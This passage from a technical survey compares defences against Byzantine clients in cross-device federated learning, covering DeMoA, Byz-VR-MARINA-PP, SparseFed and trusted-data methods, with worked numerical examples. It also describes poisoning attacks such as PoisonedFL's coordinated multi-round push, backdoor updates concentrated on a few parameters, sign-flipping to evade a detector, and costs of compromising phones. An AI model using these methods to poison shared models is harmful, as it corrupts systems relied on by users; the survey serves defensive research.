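a formula that Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give in a slightly different form. With δ = 5% and r = 10, attackers would make up 34% of a typical cohort. A larger cohort would not help, because the excess is no longer due to chance. The waiting periods that Google introduced for privacy offer some protection. If every phone must wait at least 24 hours between visits, one that is always connected can take part no more than once a day, and an honest phone that charges every night has the same limit.

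Attackers can also increase their share of a round by responding quickly. Servers often start a round with more devices than they need, because some will drop out, and finish once enough have reported. Suppose a server needs 1,000 reports and starts with 1,250 phones, of which 250 are Byzantine. If the attackers always answer first, their share rises from 20% of the phones to 25% of the reports.

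The cohort condition can still hold under uneven availability. Its proof adds up the risks of the individual rounds, so the rounds do not have to be independent. But each cohort must be a random sample from a pool in which attackers do not exceed the assumed share. An operator would therefore have to apply the formula to the hour of the day when attackers make up the largest share of available devices, instead of to the population as a whole.

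Google's newer system gives the server more control over which phones' data it uses in each round, because a phone does not have to be online when the server uses its uploaded data. Daly and colleagues report that the system can use each device's data an equal number of times. The server could also draw its cohorts at random from the uploads, as the proof requires. An attacker would then gain nothing from being online during training when few other phones are, although phones that rarely meet the conditions for uploading would still be under-represented.

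## Algorithms for clients that come and go

Several published algorithms let clients miss rounds. Some store only an aggregate, so they can run on any number of phones, but all of these except Byz-VR-MARINA-PP are vulnerable to time-coupled attacks. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP needs occasional rounds with a very large cohort. DeMoA stores a vector for every client and has a proof that covers time-coupled attacks, but its guarantee is useful only if clients return dozens of times.

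### Clustering and a momentum check

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates*, objected that earlier work on momentum had considered only the cross-silo setting. They also wanted a defence that works when the server does not know who sent an update. Their server processes each round in two stages:

1. It compares the directions of all updates and sorts them into two clusters. If even the most similar pair across the two clusters has a cosine similarity below 0.02, it discards the smaller cluster. It then takes the coordinate-wise median of the remaining updates.
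2. It adds this median to a running average of past results, with β = 0.5, and computes the cosine similarity between the median and the new average. If the similarity is zero or negative, the model stays where it is. Otherwise the server takes a step against the average, and the step is longer the more closely the two agree.

The second stage is meant for rounds in which attackers dominate the cohort, but it can miss the largest attacks. Suppose the running average is 1 and attackers with a majority produce a median of −9. The new average is −4, which has the same sign as −9, so the similarity is 1 and the server takes a full step in the wrong direction. If the attackers had produced −0.5, the new average would have been 0.25 and the server would have rejected the round. Comparing the median with the old average instead would fix this.

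A time-coupled attack passes the check for another reason. In the running example, the median at w = 1 is about −2.2 in every round, so the running average also tends to −2.2 and the two agree. Only the clustering could stop such an attack. Li and colleagues present the method's independence from clients' identities as a privacy advantage, but it also makes the method permutation-invariant when each client sends one gradient, so the lower bound of order δσ²/μ applies.

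In their cross-device test, Li and colleagues used 100 clients, 34 of them malicious, and sampled 20 per round. With this sampling, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 2.7% of rounds, and each client returns after five rounds on average. On MNIST, when the malicious clients labelled every image as the same digit, the method's error was 1.5%, compared with 10% for the trimmed mean, 11% for the median and 43% for Krum.

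Li and colleagues tested the two standard time-coupled attacks only in their cross-silo setting, with 20 clients, 7 of them malicious. Their method came closer than the other rules to the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers. But in both attacks all attackers send the same vector, which probably makes them easy to cluster, whereas the attackers in the proof of the lower bound imitate honest noise. Li and colleagues give no convergence theorem.

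### Nesterov's momentum at the server

*A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* also keeps the momentum, a standard way to speed up training, at the server. If a is the robust aggregate of the current round's gradients, the server updates a stored vector z to βz + a and then takes a step against a + βz, using the new z. The clients store nothing, which the paper recommends for devices that take part intermittently, but its algorithm has every client upload a gradient in every round.

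This method is also permutation-invariant. If the attackers in the running example always stay one standard deviation below the honest mean and the server uses the median, the model settles at about w = 3.2. With momentum, it reaches the same point sooner.

The paper's main theorem seems more encouraging. Its bound has one part that depends on the starting point and another that depends on noise and attackers. For a given step size, setting β to 0.9 divides the first part by 10 and multiplies the second by 172. The second part is also proportional to the step size, so small enough steps seem able to remove it.

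However, the theorem assumes that the aggregate points broadly in the direction of the true gradient. This fails at w = 1, where the true gradient is 1 and the median is −2.2. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail near the best model and gives a second bound without it. That bound contains a permanent error proportional to σ² plus the heterogeneity, which is consistent with the lower bound. The paper concludes that momentum cannot reduce the error floor set by the aggregation rule.

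Its experiments had up to 500 clients, all reporting in every round. The method usually learned faster than worker momentum. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, for example, each client uploaded about 60 GB before the model reached 54% accuracy, compared with 110 GB for worker momentum. The experiments tested four attacks, but not *A Little Is Enough*.

### Replacing history with trusted data

In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first used aggregate memory and then abandoned it. Their first method, DRAG, assumes honest clients. The server keeps a running average of past combined updates as a reference direction, and each client turns its own update towards that direction, turning it more the further it points away.

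For training with Byzantine clients, Xiao and colleagues replaced the running average with a direction that the server computes in each round from a small data set it has vetted. The server also turns the clients' updates itself, since attackers would skip that step. Xiao and colleagues prove convergence with sampled clients and relax the usual limit on the share of attackers.

This defence stores nothing about any client, so the size of the population does not matter. But the server's data must resemble the clients' data. For a phone keyboard, the server would need text like what people type in private, and federated learning is supposed to leave that kind of text on their phones.

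### Clipped gradient differences

Byz-VR-MARINA, described earlier, stores only an aggregate but escapes the lower bound because the noise in its messages shrinks as training converges. Malinovsky and colleagues extended it to sampled clients in Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, where PP stands for partial participation. The server stores an estimate g of the gradient. Each round has four steps:

1. The server takes a step against g, which moves the model from x to x′. It then decides at random whether the round will be exact, with a small probability q, or ordinary.
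2. In an ordinary round, it samples C clients. Each draws a batch from its own data, computes the batch's gradient at both x and x′, and sends the difference.
3. The server shortens any difference longer than 2L‖x′ − x‖ to that length, where L limits how fast the gradient on any one example can change. It combines the results with a robust rule and adds the outcome to g.
4. In an exact round, it samples a larger cohort instead. Each client sends the gradient on all its data, and the robust aggregate of these gradients replaces g.

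In the running example, where L = 1, suppose that w = 1, g = 1 and the step size is 0.1, so an ordinary round moves the model to 0.9. An honest client's gradient is w plus an error that depends only on the batch. The client uses the same batch at both models, so the error cancels in the difference between its two gradients, and every honest client sends exactly −0.1. Attackers can no longer pass off a different value as noise, and the median is −0.1 as long as they are a minority. For other losses the noise does not cancel completely, but it shrinks in proportion to the distance the model has moved.

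Clipping limits the damage even if the whole cohort is Byzantine. The radius is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the attackers can set g to anything between 0.8 and 1.2 when it should be 0.9. With clipping, the next step is therefore wrong by at most 0.03, whereas in the earlier example of a round dominated by attackers, a median of −9,000 moved the model from 1 to 901. The limit works because an honest gradient cannot change by more than L times the distance the model moved, and the server allows attackers only twice that change.

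The proof holds even if the server samples only one client in each ordinary round. Apart from an error that more rounds do not remove, the squared gradient falls as 1/T over T rounds, compared with 1/√T for worker momentum. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), which also presents the method, notes that other provably robust methods need full or nearly full participation, or extra assumptions.

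Phones could run most of this algorithm. As written, the algorithm has the server broadcast g to all clients in every round so that each can update its copy of the model. The server could instead send the two latest models to only the sampled clients, and clients would then need neither memory nor identifiers.

### The cost of exact rounds

The server does not clip in exact rounds, so attackers must never exceed the share δ that the robust rule can tolerate. Malinovsky and colleagues guarantee this with a cohort of at least

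δ_real · n/δ

clients, where δ_real is the true share of attackers among all n clients. For 10 million phones, 1% of them Byzantine, and a rule that tolerates 25%, an exact round needs 400,000 phones. That is about 60 times Gboard's cohort of 6,500.

This cohort is safe even if it contains every attacker in the population. With random sampling and a 1% risk of failure, the formula from the previous section gives a cohort of only 24 phones for 10,000 exact rounds. But the theorem bounds an average over all possible runs, and one unclipped round that attackers win can do unlimited harm to that average. The larger cohort also protects against attackers who choose when to take part. Maric and Abbas describe attackers who stay inactive while honest clients dominate and wait for a better opportunity. In Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, clients learn which rounds are exact, so such attackers would know when to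 respond.

Exact rounds can be rare, which keeps average communication low. With 1,000 phones in ordinary rounds and q = 1/400, the average is about 2,000 phones per round. But a small q weakens the guarantee, partly because the largest step size that the proof allows shrinks roughly in proportion to q. With no compression and c = 1, that step size is about 1/(2,600L) in this example. Training would be slow but usable. On the loss ½w², without noise or attackers, 5,000 such steps would take w from 50 to about 7.

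The permanent error is a more serious problem. It is of order δζ²/q, which is 400 times the δζ² that no algorithm can avoid. A phone with 25 examples can easily compute an exact gradient, but the differences between phones remain as heterogeneity. In the earlier example, small data sets alone gave ζ² = 4. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the squared gradient norm is about 12,800, which allows a gradient of length 113. The gradient at the starting point w = 50 has length 50, so the starting point already satisfies the guarantee.

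Raising q to 1/40 would divide the error bound by ten, but the average round would then need about 11,000 phones. The factor 1/q in the bound may come only from the method of proof, since DeMoA's guarantee does not contain it.

### A version with momentum

Malinovsky and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, all holding the same data. Four clients took part in each round. The attackers followed the protocol until they made up a majority of a round's participants, which happens in about 3% of rounds, and then sent the vector pointing from the current model to the starting point. The model converged to the exact solution with clipping, but never got away from the starting point without it.

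For neural networks they used a different algorithm, because variance reduction of this kind works poorly there. Each client sends its momentum mᵢ, and the server computes

g_new = g + AGG(clipped differences mᵢ − g).

This is one pass of centred clipping with a robust rule in place of the average and a radius proportional to the model's last step. That step is itself proportional to g, so attackers who shrink g also shrink the radius. With a smaller radius, g can grow back only slowly, and the algorithm has no exact rounds to reset it.

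On MNIST, with 5 of 20 clients malicious, the aggregation rules did as well or better with clipping than without it. Only the clipped versions withstood the attack that pulls the model back to its starting point. The momentum version has no convergence proof, which Malinovsky and colleagues list as an open problem. It also depends on clients returning, since a client on its first visit has only a fresh gradient to send.

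### Delayed momentum aggregation

Otsuka and colleagues took the opposite approach with delayed momentum aggregation (DeMoA). The server keeps one momentum vector for every client and applies the robust rule to all of them each round, including those of absent clients. If 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and a round samples only two clients, both attackers, those two can replace only their own vectors. The rule still receives 20 honest vectors, so attackers cannot gain a majority in any round.

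Each client takes part in a round with probability p, independently of the others. The server updates its vector as follows:

- if the client is absent, m becomes (1 − αp)m;
- if the client is present, m becomes (1 − αp)m + α × (fresh gradient).

The number α corresponds to 1 − β in worker momentum. In the paper the client does the addition, but the server could do it instead, and phones would then store nothing.

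The factor 1 − αp keeps the vector correct on average. A client is present in a share p of rounds and adds α times its gradient in each, so the vector gains αp times the gradient per round on average. The factor also shrinks the vector by a fraction αp each round, and the gain and loss balance when the vector equals the gradient. For small α, the noise in the vector has a variance of about ασ²/2, nearly the same as with ordinary worker momentum, and this low variance protects against time-coupled attacks.

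The server needs each client's participation rate to keep the balance. A phone's stored vector settles at twice its gradient if the phone is available twice as often as the server assumes, and at half its gradient if it is available half as often. The vectors of honest phones would then differ even if all phones had the same data.

### Why the stored vectors shrink

It may seem simpler to leave an absent client's vector unchanged and to multiply by 1 − α only when the client returns. Otsuka and colleagues argue that this adds variance. If gradients have no noise, random participation adds a variance of α²p(1 − p)‖∇‖² per round in DeMoA, where ∇ is the client's current gradient. For the simpler design with stored vector v, they give

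α²p(1 − p)(‖v‖² + ‖∇‖²),

which is always at least as large.

This formula leaves out a cross term. A returning client moves its vector a fraction α of the way from v to ∇, so the exact variance is α²p(1 − p)‖∇ − v‖². Shrinking therefore reduces the variance only if v is further from the current gradient than zero is.

Both cases occur. If a phone stored 50 long ago and the gradient is now 1, ‖∇ − v‖² is 2,401 and shrinking helps a lot. But if the gradient stays at 1, the simpler design holds exactly 1 in every round, while DeMoA's vector, with α = 0.9 and p = 0.1, would vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.65. So the choice depends on how quickly the model moves between visits. The convergence proof does not use the comparison, so the error does not affect it.

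### A guarantee that counts visits

The theorem for DeMoA bounds the average squared gradient over T rounds by a quantity of order

cδζ² + A/√(pT) + B/(pT),

where A and B depend on the noise, the heterogeneity and the starting point. The first term is the unavoidable floor, with no increase for absent clients. The other terms depend on T only through pT, the average number of times a client takes part. Measured by visits, the guarantee is about as good as with full participation.

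This dependence on visits is the main obstacle for phones. With the constants in the proof, the bound is never below 76LΔ/(pT), where Δ is the initial excess loss and pT is the average number of times each client takes part. The squared gradient of the untrained model is at most 2LΔ, so the bound guarantees no improvement on that model until pT reaches about 38. In Gboard's Japanese run, pT was about 0.55. Even with a population of only a million devices, it would have been about 20.

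The step size can be at most p/(√90 · L), because old vectors stay in the average for about 1/(αp) rounds and the model must not move far in that time. If the server samples 1,000 of 10 million phones, p is 0.0001 and the largest step size is about 0.00001/L. At that step size, 5,000 rounds without noise on the loss ½w² would only take w from 50 to about 47.

The analysis also assumes that every client takes part in the first round. An operator can arrange this for 25 organisations but not for 10 million phones, because some will always be switched off.

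The last condition limits the share of attackers to

δ < 1/(60c(B² + α(1 − p))),

where B² again measures how heterogeneity grows with the gradient. In an example with B = 0, α = 1 and c = 10, Otsuka and colleagues get a limit of 1/(600(1 − p)). They call this mild because it does not fall to zero as p does. But at 10% participation it allows only 0.19% of clients to be Byzantine, which means none at all in a group of 25. With c = 4000, the constant proved for centred clipping, it allows about one client in 216,000.

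A smaller α relaxes the limit. With c = 10 and B = 0, α must be below about 0.009 to cover an attacker share of 20%. Each stored vector then averages over roughly 100 visits, which again requires clients to return often.

### A median over mostly empty records

Suppose the operator skips the first full round and starts with every stored vector at zero, again with 1,000 of 10 million phones per round. After 5,000 rounds, 61% of the phones have never taken part, so their stored vectors are still zero. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are therefore both zero in every round, and the model does not move during the run, whether or not there are attackers.

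Half of the phones will have taken part after about 6,900 rounds. Even then, the median of a coordinate moves away from zero only when more than half of all stored values have the same sign. A plain average of the vectors would change the model from the first round, but it gives no protection against Byzantine attacks.

Small groups do not reveal this problem. With 25 clients and 10% participation, more than half have usually taken part after seven rounds.

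If the operator could arrange the full first round, the records would start with real gradients. But 61% of the phones would never replace theirs, and after 5,000 rounds those gradients would still have at least 61% of their original length, so the median would mostly reflect gradients at the untrained model.

### What the DeMoA experiments tested

In the tests described in the previous section, with 5 Byzantine clients out of 25, federated averaging collapsed. DeMoA with centred clipping had the highest final accuracy under most of the five attacks. The momentum version of Byz-VR-MARINA-PP was generally stable but less accurate, and it sometimes failed completely when clients' data differed. The MNIST runs lasted 300 rounds at 50% participation, so each client took part about 150 times.

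DeMoA did poorly with some of the other aggregation rules. Otsuka and colleagues explain that low participation and many attackers together exceeded what those rules could tolerate. Keeping attackers in the minority is therefore not always enough, because honest vectors of different ages also differ more from one another.

It is unclear how much of the success came from noise reduction. The paper gives α = 0.9 for the tests. If α means the same there as in the algorithm, the stored average only halves the noise variance, and the success came mainly from attackers never having a majority.

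None of the attacks was designed to target the stored vectors, although the mimic attack adapts to the honest clients' messages. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any attack, including one designed to target the stored vectors. But the theorem does not cover 20% attackers with these settings, so neither the proof nor the tests show how well DeMoA would withstand an attack on the stored vectors in this case.

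DeMoA offers some protection against attackers who choose their rounds, because each attacker has at most one vector, however often it takes part. But the attackers' vectors would be fresh while those of absent honest clients shrink, and the proof assumes that all clients take part at the same rate. Maric and Abbas suggest that a server should limit the weight of clients that take part unusually often, and collect updates over several rounds if too few arrive in one. The first measure needs identifiers, and the second mixes gradients from different models. Maric and Abbas add that a rigorous guarantee over time would have to specify how repeated participation and old updates affect a client's influence.

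### A larger cache

*SWB-DM* (Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues, September 2026) builds on DeMoA. The server stores each client's latest trained model instead of its momentum, and does not shrink this model while the client is away. The aggregation rule, SWB, randomly rotates blocks of parameters, sorts the values within each client's block, and takes a trimmed mean across clients. It then puts the parameters back in order by copying the order from the client whose block is most typical. Saranraj and colleagues say that this last step has no formal guarantee, and they take the form of their error bound from general theory.

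In their experiments, SWB-DM did worse than plain averaging when few clients had reported. With 20 clients, two per round and no attackers, it reached 23% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 10 rounds, compared with 53% for plain averaging without a cache. Another 15 rounds at this participation rate raised SWB-DM's accuracy by about 15 points, averaged over all attack settings.

They also ran a test with 500 clients, 50 per round, again without attackers.

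| Method | Vectors combined per round | Accuracy after 10 rounds | Accuracy after 40 rounds | Aggregation time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50 | 30.3% | not reported | 0.01 s |
| Median | 50 | 24.4% | not reported | 0.02 s |
| Median over the cache | 500 | 8.6% | 20.6% | 3.4 s |
| SWB-DM | 500 | 8.7% | 17.2% | 13.4 s |

Random guessing gives 10%, so neither method with a cache had learned anything useful after 10 rounds. This may be because about 35% of the clients had never taken part by then, and many of the stored models were several rounds old. The improvement by round 40 fits this explanation, but each client had still taken part only about four times.

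Aggregation time would also be a problem. At the same speed, a median over 10 million stored models would take about 19 hours per round, even for this small network of 545,098 parameters. More hardware could shorten that, but it would not change the number of visits per phone.

Without a cache, very small cohorts failed in other ways. In one test with two clients per round, Krum had too few inputs for its guarantee to apply. By the seventh round it had selected an attacker's model, and nearly every parameter became an invalid number. FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data, was the only method that never collapsed in the main experiments. Saranraj and colleagues leave attacks by clients who know what the cache contains to future work.

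### How the algorithms compare

The table lists the largest published test of each algorithm among those discussed here.

| Algorithm | Stored between rounds | Must clients be identifiable or return? | Guarantee when clients are absent | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with a momentum check (Li and colleagues) | one combined vector | no | none | 100 clients, 20 per round |
| Server-side Nesterov momentum | one combined vector | no | none; the theorem has every client report | 500 clients, all in every round |
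| Byz-VR-MARINA-PP (Malinovsky and colleagues) | latest models and gradient estimate | no | error of order δζ²/q, with very large exact rounds | 20 clients, 4 per round |
| Its momentum version | gradient estimate, and each client's momentum | clients must return | none | 25 clients, 2 or 3 per round |
| DeMoA (Otsuka and colleagues) | one vector per client | both | error of order δζ² after many visits, for a small share of attackers | 25 clients, 2 or 3 per round |
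| SWB-DM (Saranraj and colleagues) | one model per client | both | none | 500 clients, 50 per round, without attackers |

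## Whether cross-device training needs this kind of defence

No published defence gives phones the protection that worker momentum gives a small group of organisations. This gap would matter little if attackers controlled too few phones to do harm, if phones that appear only once could not sustain an attack, or if less demanding defences worked as well. Attackers are probably few in large, well-guarded systems. But rare participation hinders defenders more than attackers, and the less demanding defences mostly limit a time-coupled attack without stopping it.

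### How many phones an attacker can control

Poisoning studies commonly assume that attackers control 20% to 50% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) called this assumption unrealistic for phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control about 250 million devices.

They consider two kinds of attacker realistic. A data poisoner changes the data on a phone but not the training software, and might reach 0.1% of clients. A model poisoner takes over the phone and can send any update, but might reach only 0.01% of clients because the attack is expensive. The attacker must buy phones at about $25 each and break their protections, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones. The attacker must also evade Android's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone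 with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

With so few attackers, the errors described in earlier sections become very small. In the example behind the lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms, a Byzantine share of 24% caused an unavoidable excess loss of ½. That loss is proportional to the share, so a share of 0.01% would cause an excess loss of about 0.0002.

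Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

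These FEMNIST results come from the paper's introduction, but a later section puts the losses at about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The 0.01% figure is also unclear for CIFAR-10, where it would be a tenth of a client.

The model-poisoning results make plain averaging look safer than it is, because the reported accuracy is the highest reached at any point in training. A model that did well until round 300 and then collapsed would still score well. The attackers multiply their updates by an enormous number, so one compromised client in one round is enough to destroy the model. With three compromised clients in the FEMNIST test, there is about an 89% chance that at least one takes part within 500 rounds. In Gboard's cohorts of 6,500, if 0.01% of clients were compromised, about half of all rounds would include an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger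 cohorts make this attack worse.

Their results for norm bounding are more convincing. The server scales any update whose norm exceeds a fixed limit down to that limit, then averages the updates. At the realistic shares of attackers, no attack reduced accuracy by more than one point on any of the three data sets, and in most settings this was still true with 1% of clients compromised. They also ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates to see whether slow poisoning would add up. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding and not at all under MultiKrum or the trimmed mean.

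Data poisoning is even easier to contain. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it had a negligible effect on plain averaging when up to 1% of clients were compromised, even if each used 1,000 times as much data as an honest client. Data poisoning is the relevant threat for Google's newer system, where a malicious phone can only supply false data.

The percentages depend on which phones one counts. Out of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. But Gboard trains separate models for different languages, and the smallest population in the estimates by Xu and colleagues was 0.8 million. In that population, 0.01% is 80 phones and 1% is 8,000, which would cost $200,000. The engineering would cost extra, but a determined attacker could plausibly exceed the assumed share for a small language.

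Fake clients could raise the share of malicious clients much further, but Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep them out. *XFED* tested 10,000 clients with 1% sampled per round, and its attack did more damage as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the cost of fake and compromised clients. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 but that only one in 100 runs the target app, so compromising 100 genuine clients costs $10,000, while 112 fake ones cost $112.

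In a $500 mixed attack, the attacker compromises five genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to 106 fake clients. On CIFAR-10 with norm bounding, this reduced accuracy to 44.8%, nearly as low as the 41.7% from 100 compromised clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached 86.6% in a similar set-up without an attack.

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that nobody could add fake clients to Gboard or Siri on this scale, but they think apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable. Their results therefore do not contradict the earlier study, which shares an author with theirs. *BadSampler* (2024), which proposes another poisoning attack, also keeps its experiments within realistic ranges for production systems. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation, often with inconsistent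 settings.

### Attacking without returning

A phone that takes part once can send only one harmful update, but an attacker can still spread an attack over many rounds by using different phones in different rounds.

Suppose a server samples 1,000 of 10 million phones in each of 5,000 rounds, and 1% of the phones are Byzantine. About ten attackers take part in each round, and each attacker is sampled an average of 0.5 times over the whole run. With the gradients of the running example, the attackers send values 10 below the honest mean and shift the average by 0.1 per round. Honest noise shifts it by about 0.3 in a random direction. Over 5,000 rounds at the same w, the noise would add up to about 22 and the attackers' shifts to 500. The attackers' total would be the same whether the same ten phones attacked in every round or ten new ones did.

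Honest phones gain no similar advantage from acting together. Their noise largely cancels in the model's movement, but each phone's own message stays as noisy as before, and that noise hides the attackers. Attackers only have to agree on a direction beforehand, but a history-based defence needs repeated reports from each client. Worker momentum, for example, reduces the noise in a phone's messages only if the same phone returns.

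PoisonedFL, an attack published in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), already works this way. Before training starts, the attacker chooses at random whether to push each parameter up or down, and all fake clients push in these directions in every round. They imitate the relative sizes of honest changes, which the attacker estimates from successive versions of the model. Every round, the attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen directions over the last 50 rounds more than chance would explain. If it has not, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the fake clients make them smaller.

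The fake clients all send the same update and none needs a history of its own, so a phone that participates in training only once could still take part in the attack. It would need the list of directions, which it can generate from a short random seed, and the current size of the push, which the attacker can work out from models that other fake clients have received.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, and a tenth of these clients took part in each round. On MNIST, it raised the share of misclassified images from 2.3% to 90.3% under norm bounding and from 4.7% to 90.0% under FLDetector. The *A Little Is Enough* attack left the error under norm bounding at 2.5%.

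Several older attacks did badly because they changed direction during training and so cancelled much of their own effect. In one attack, more than 40% of the parameters switched direction between consecutive rounds late in training.

One client in six was fake in this test, far more than would be realistic for Gboard. The test shows that attackers can coordinate over many rounds without knowing the defence or the honest clients' data, but it does not show that a few phones could do the same damage. None of the eight defences combined worker momentum with a robust rule. Xie and colleagues did try a detector that looks for clients whose updates keep the same signs from round to round, but fake clients evaded it by flipping a few signs at random, which barely weakened the attack.

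### Larger cohorts and more work per visit

Larger cohorts make rounds with an attacker majority rarer, but they don't change σ² or ζ². Shejwalkar and colleagues found that cohort size had no noticeable effect on attacks against robust rules.

More local steps reduce the δσ² part of the error but not the δζ² part, as the analysis of FedRo showed.

### Clipping and added noise

Norm bounding limits how far attackers can exploit σ² and ζ², but it does not reduce them either. The bound must be about the length of an honest update, which both noise and heterogeneity increase.

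In the running example, honest gradients have a standard deviation of 10, so a clipping limit of 30 leaves nearly all of them unchanged. If the attackers always send −30 and make up 0.01% of the clients, the model settles at about w = 0.003 instead of 0. With 1% it settles at about 0.3, and with 20% at about 7.5. The excess loss grows roughly with the square of the attackers' share, so clipping can be nearly perfect against a few compromised phones but fail against many fake ones.

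In a larger model, an attacker can change a few parameters by more without making the whole update unusually long. If a million parameters have equal noise, the noise in a whole update is about 1,000 times as long as the noise in one parameter. Honest clients spread this length over all the parameters, but an attacker can concentrate it on the few that matter for a backdoor. In *SparseFed*, Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) tested such an attack with 2% of devices compromised. Clipping alone did not stop it, and the model gave the attackers' answer for every example they had targeted.

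Operators can also add random noise after clipping, as they do for differential privacy. This limits the visible effect of any one phone, but the protection weakens as more phones collude. The noise does not stop attackers from steadily pushing the model in one direction, and it reduces neither part of the error. In a cross-device test without attackers, Panda and colleagues found that clipping lowered accuracy by 2 points and added noise lowered it by 20.

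### Changing only a few parameters

SparseFed, the method of Panda and colleagues, combines clipping with sparsification, which means changing only a few parameters in each round. Because each device may take part only once, their server keeps no record of individual devices:

1. Each device trains on its own data and clips its update.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the result to a stored vector.
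3. It changes only the k parameters with the largest stored values, then resets those values to zero.
4. It keeps the other values and adds to them in the next round.

Attackers who want to change particular parameters must get them into the top k, which is hard when clipping limits their updates. The main tests simulated 100,000 devices, with 100 taking part in each round. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with this defence gave the attackers' answer for 4.6% of the targeted examples, compared with 36% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean. On FEMNIST, with 35,000 devices, the figure was 2.9%, compared with 100% under clipping alone.

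SparseFed's protection can reduce accuracy substantially. Panda and colleagues write in their introduction that the loss is at most one point, but their table of results without attackers shows a loss of 3 points with k = 50,000 and 10 points with k = 1,000. They report using k = 1,000 for the CIFAR-10 network, which has seven million parameters.

The stored vector is a weakness against a time-coupled attack. Suppose attackers push one parameter by 0.001 per round, and a stored value must reach 0.5 to enter the top k. Without honest updates to that parameter, the server would apply the whole accumulated push after 500 rounds. Sparsification therefore delays the attack more than it weakens it. The delay may be enough in a short run, since 1,000 rounds with k = 1,000 can change at most a million parameters. But SparseFed has only aggregate memory and reduces neither σ² nor ζ², so both lower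 bounds still apply.

Panda and colleagues prove that attackers can move the final model by at most

Λ(1 + 2kc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ),

where Λ is the sum of all step sizes, c limits how fast the gradient changes, ρ is the largest possible contribution by attackers in a round, and γ bounds the error from sparsification. Without sparsification, the number of parameters replaces 2k and γ is zero. The bound is usually far too large to be useful. For a single-layer network c is ¼, and with k = 1,000 and Λ = 10 the middle factor is about 10²⁷.

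### Checking against trusted data

A small, trusted data set on the server can reduce both parts of the error. The proofs of the lower bounds use pairs of situations in which the clients' messages look the same, and the server can use its trusted data to tell which situation is real. The remaining error depends on how well the server's data match the clients'.

In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) gave the server only 900 examples. For handwritten characters, they generated these letters and digits from a cursive font. The server estimates how much each update would improve the model on its 900 examples and discards the worse half of the updates. It combines the rest with the geometric median, clips the result, and then trains the model briefly on its own data.

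With 450 clients, 20 per round, accuracy was about 86% without attackers or trusted data. When 60% of the clients were malicious, it fell to 4% with the geometric median alone but stayed near 80% with the full method. On CIFAR-10, with the same share of attackers, the full method reached 54% and the median alone reached 9%. Training only on the server's data gave at most about 22% on either data set, so most of the full method's accuracy came from the clients' updates.

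The attackers in these tests reversed their updates or trained on wrong labels. They did not coordinate a small push over many rounds. Mai and colleagues also give no theoretical guarantee. PoisonedFL raised the error of FLTrust, another defence that uses trusted data, from 3.4% to 88.7% on MNIST.

Poorly matched server data can also do more harm than a few attackers. Suppose the honest clients' best model is w = 0, but the best fit to the server's data is w = 0.5. Training only on the server's data would give an excess loss of 0.125. If 1% of clients trained on false data whose best fit is w = 10, plain averaging would settle at w = 0.1, with an excess loss of only 0.005.

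### Organisations have less need of the defence

History-based defences work best among a few organisations that take part in every round, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical there. An attacker would have to break into a bank or hospital with professionally maintained software and stay inside throughout training. A partner that cheated would risk a breach of contract, and hacking another partner would be a crime. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish poisoning from ordinary data breaches, in which intruders steal information quickly and do not alter the organisation's systems.

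They also tested data poisoning by an organisation's own customers or patients, with 50 organisations. The poisoning had no effect even on plain averaging, whether the poisoned records were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. If it had succeeded, a history-based defence would have been of little use, because an organisation with corrupted data looks like an honest one with unusual data.

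By this argument, attacks on organisations are unlikely, but they could still do harm. One compromised hospital among 20 is a Byzantine share of 5%, 500 times the share assumed for phones. Software faults can also produce bad updates without anyone breaking a contract. Worker momentum requires little extra computation from organisations, so it may be worth using even if attacks are rare.

### Groups of a few thousand devices

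The case for history-based defences may be strongest for groups that are larger than a consortium of hospitals and less well guarded than Gboard. Suppose a server samples 500 of 5,000 registered devices in each of 5,000 rounds. Each device takes part about 500 times, usually about ten rounds apart. Attackers who shift their reports by one standard deviation would cross the 40√t threshold at about their 19th report, or after roughly 190 rounds.

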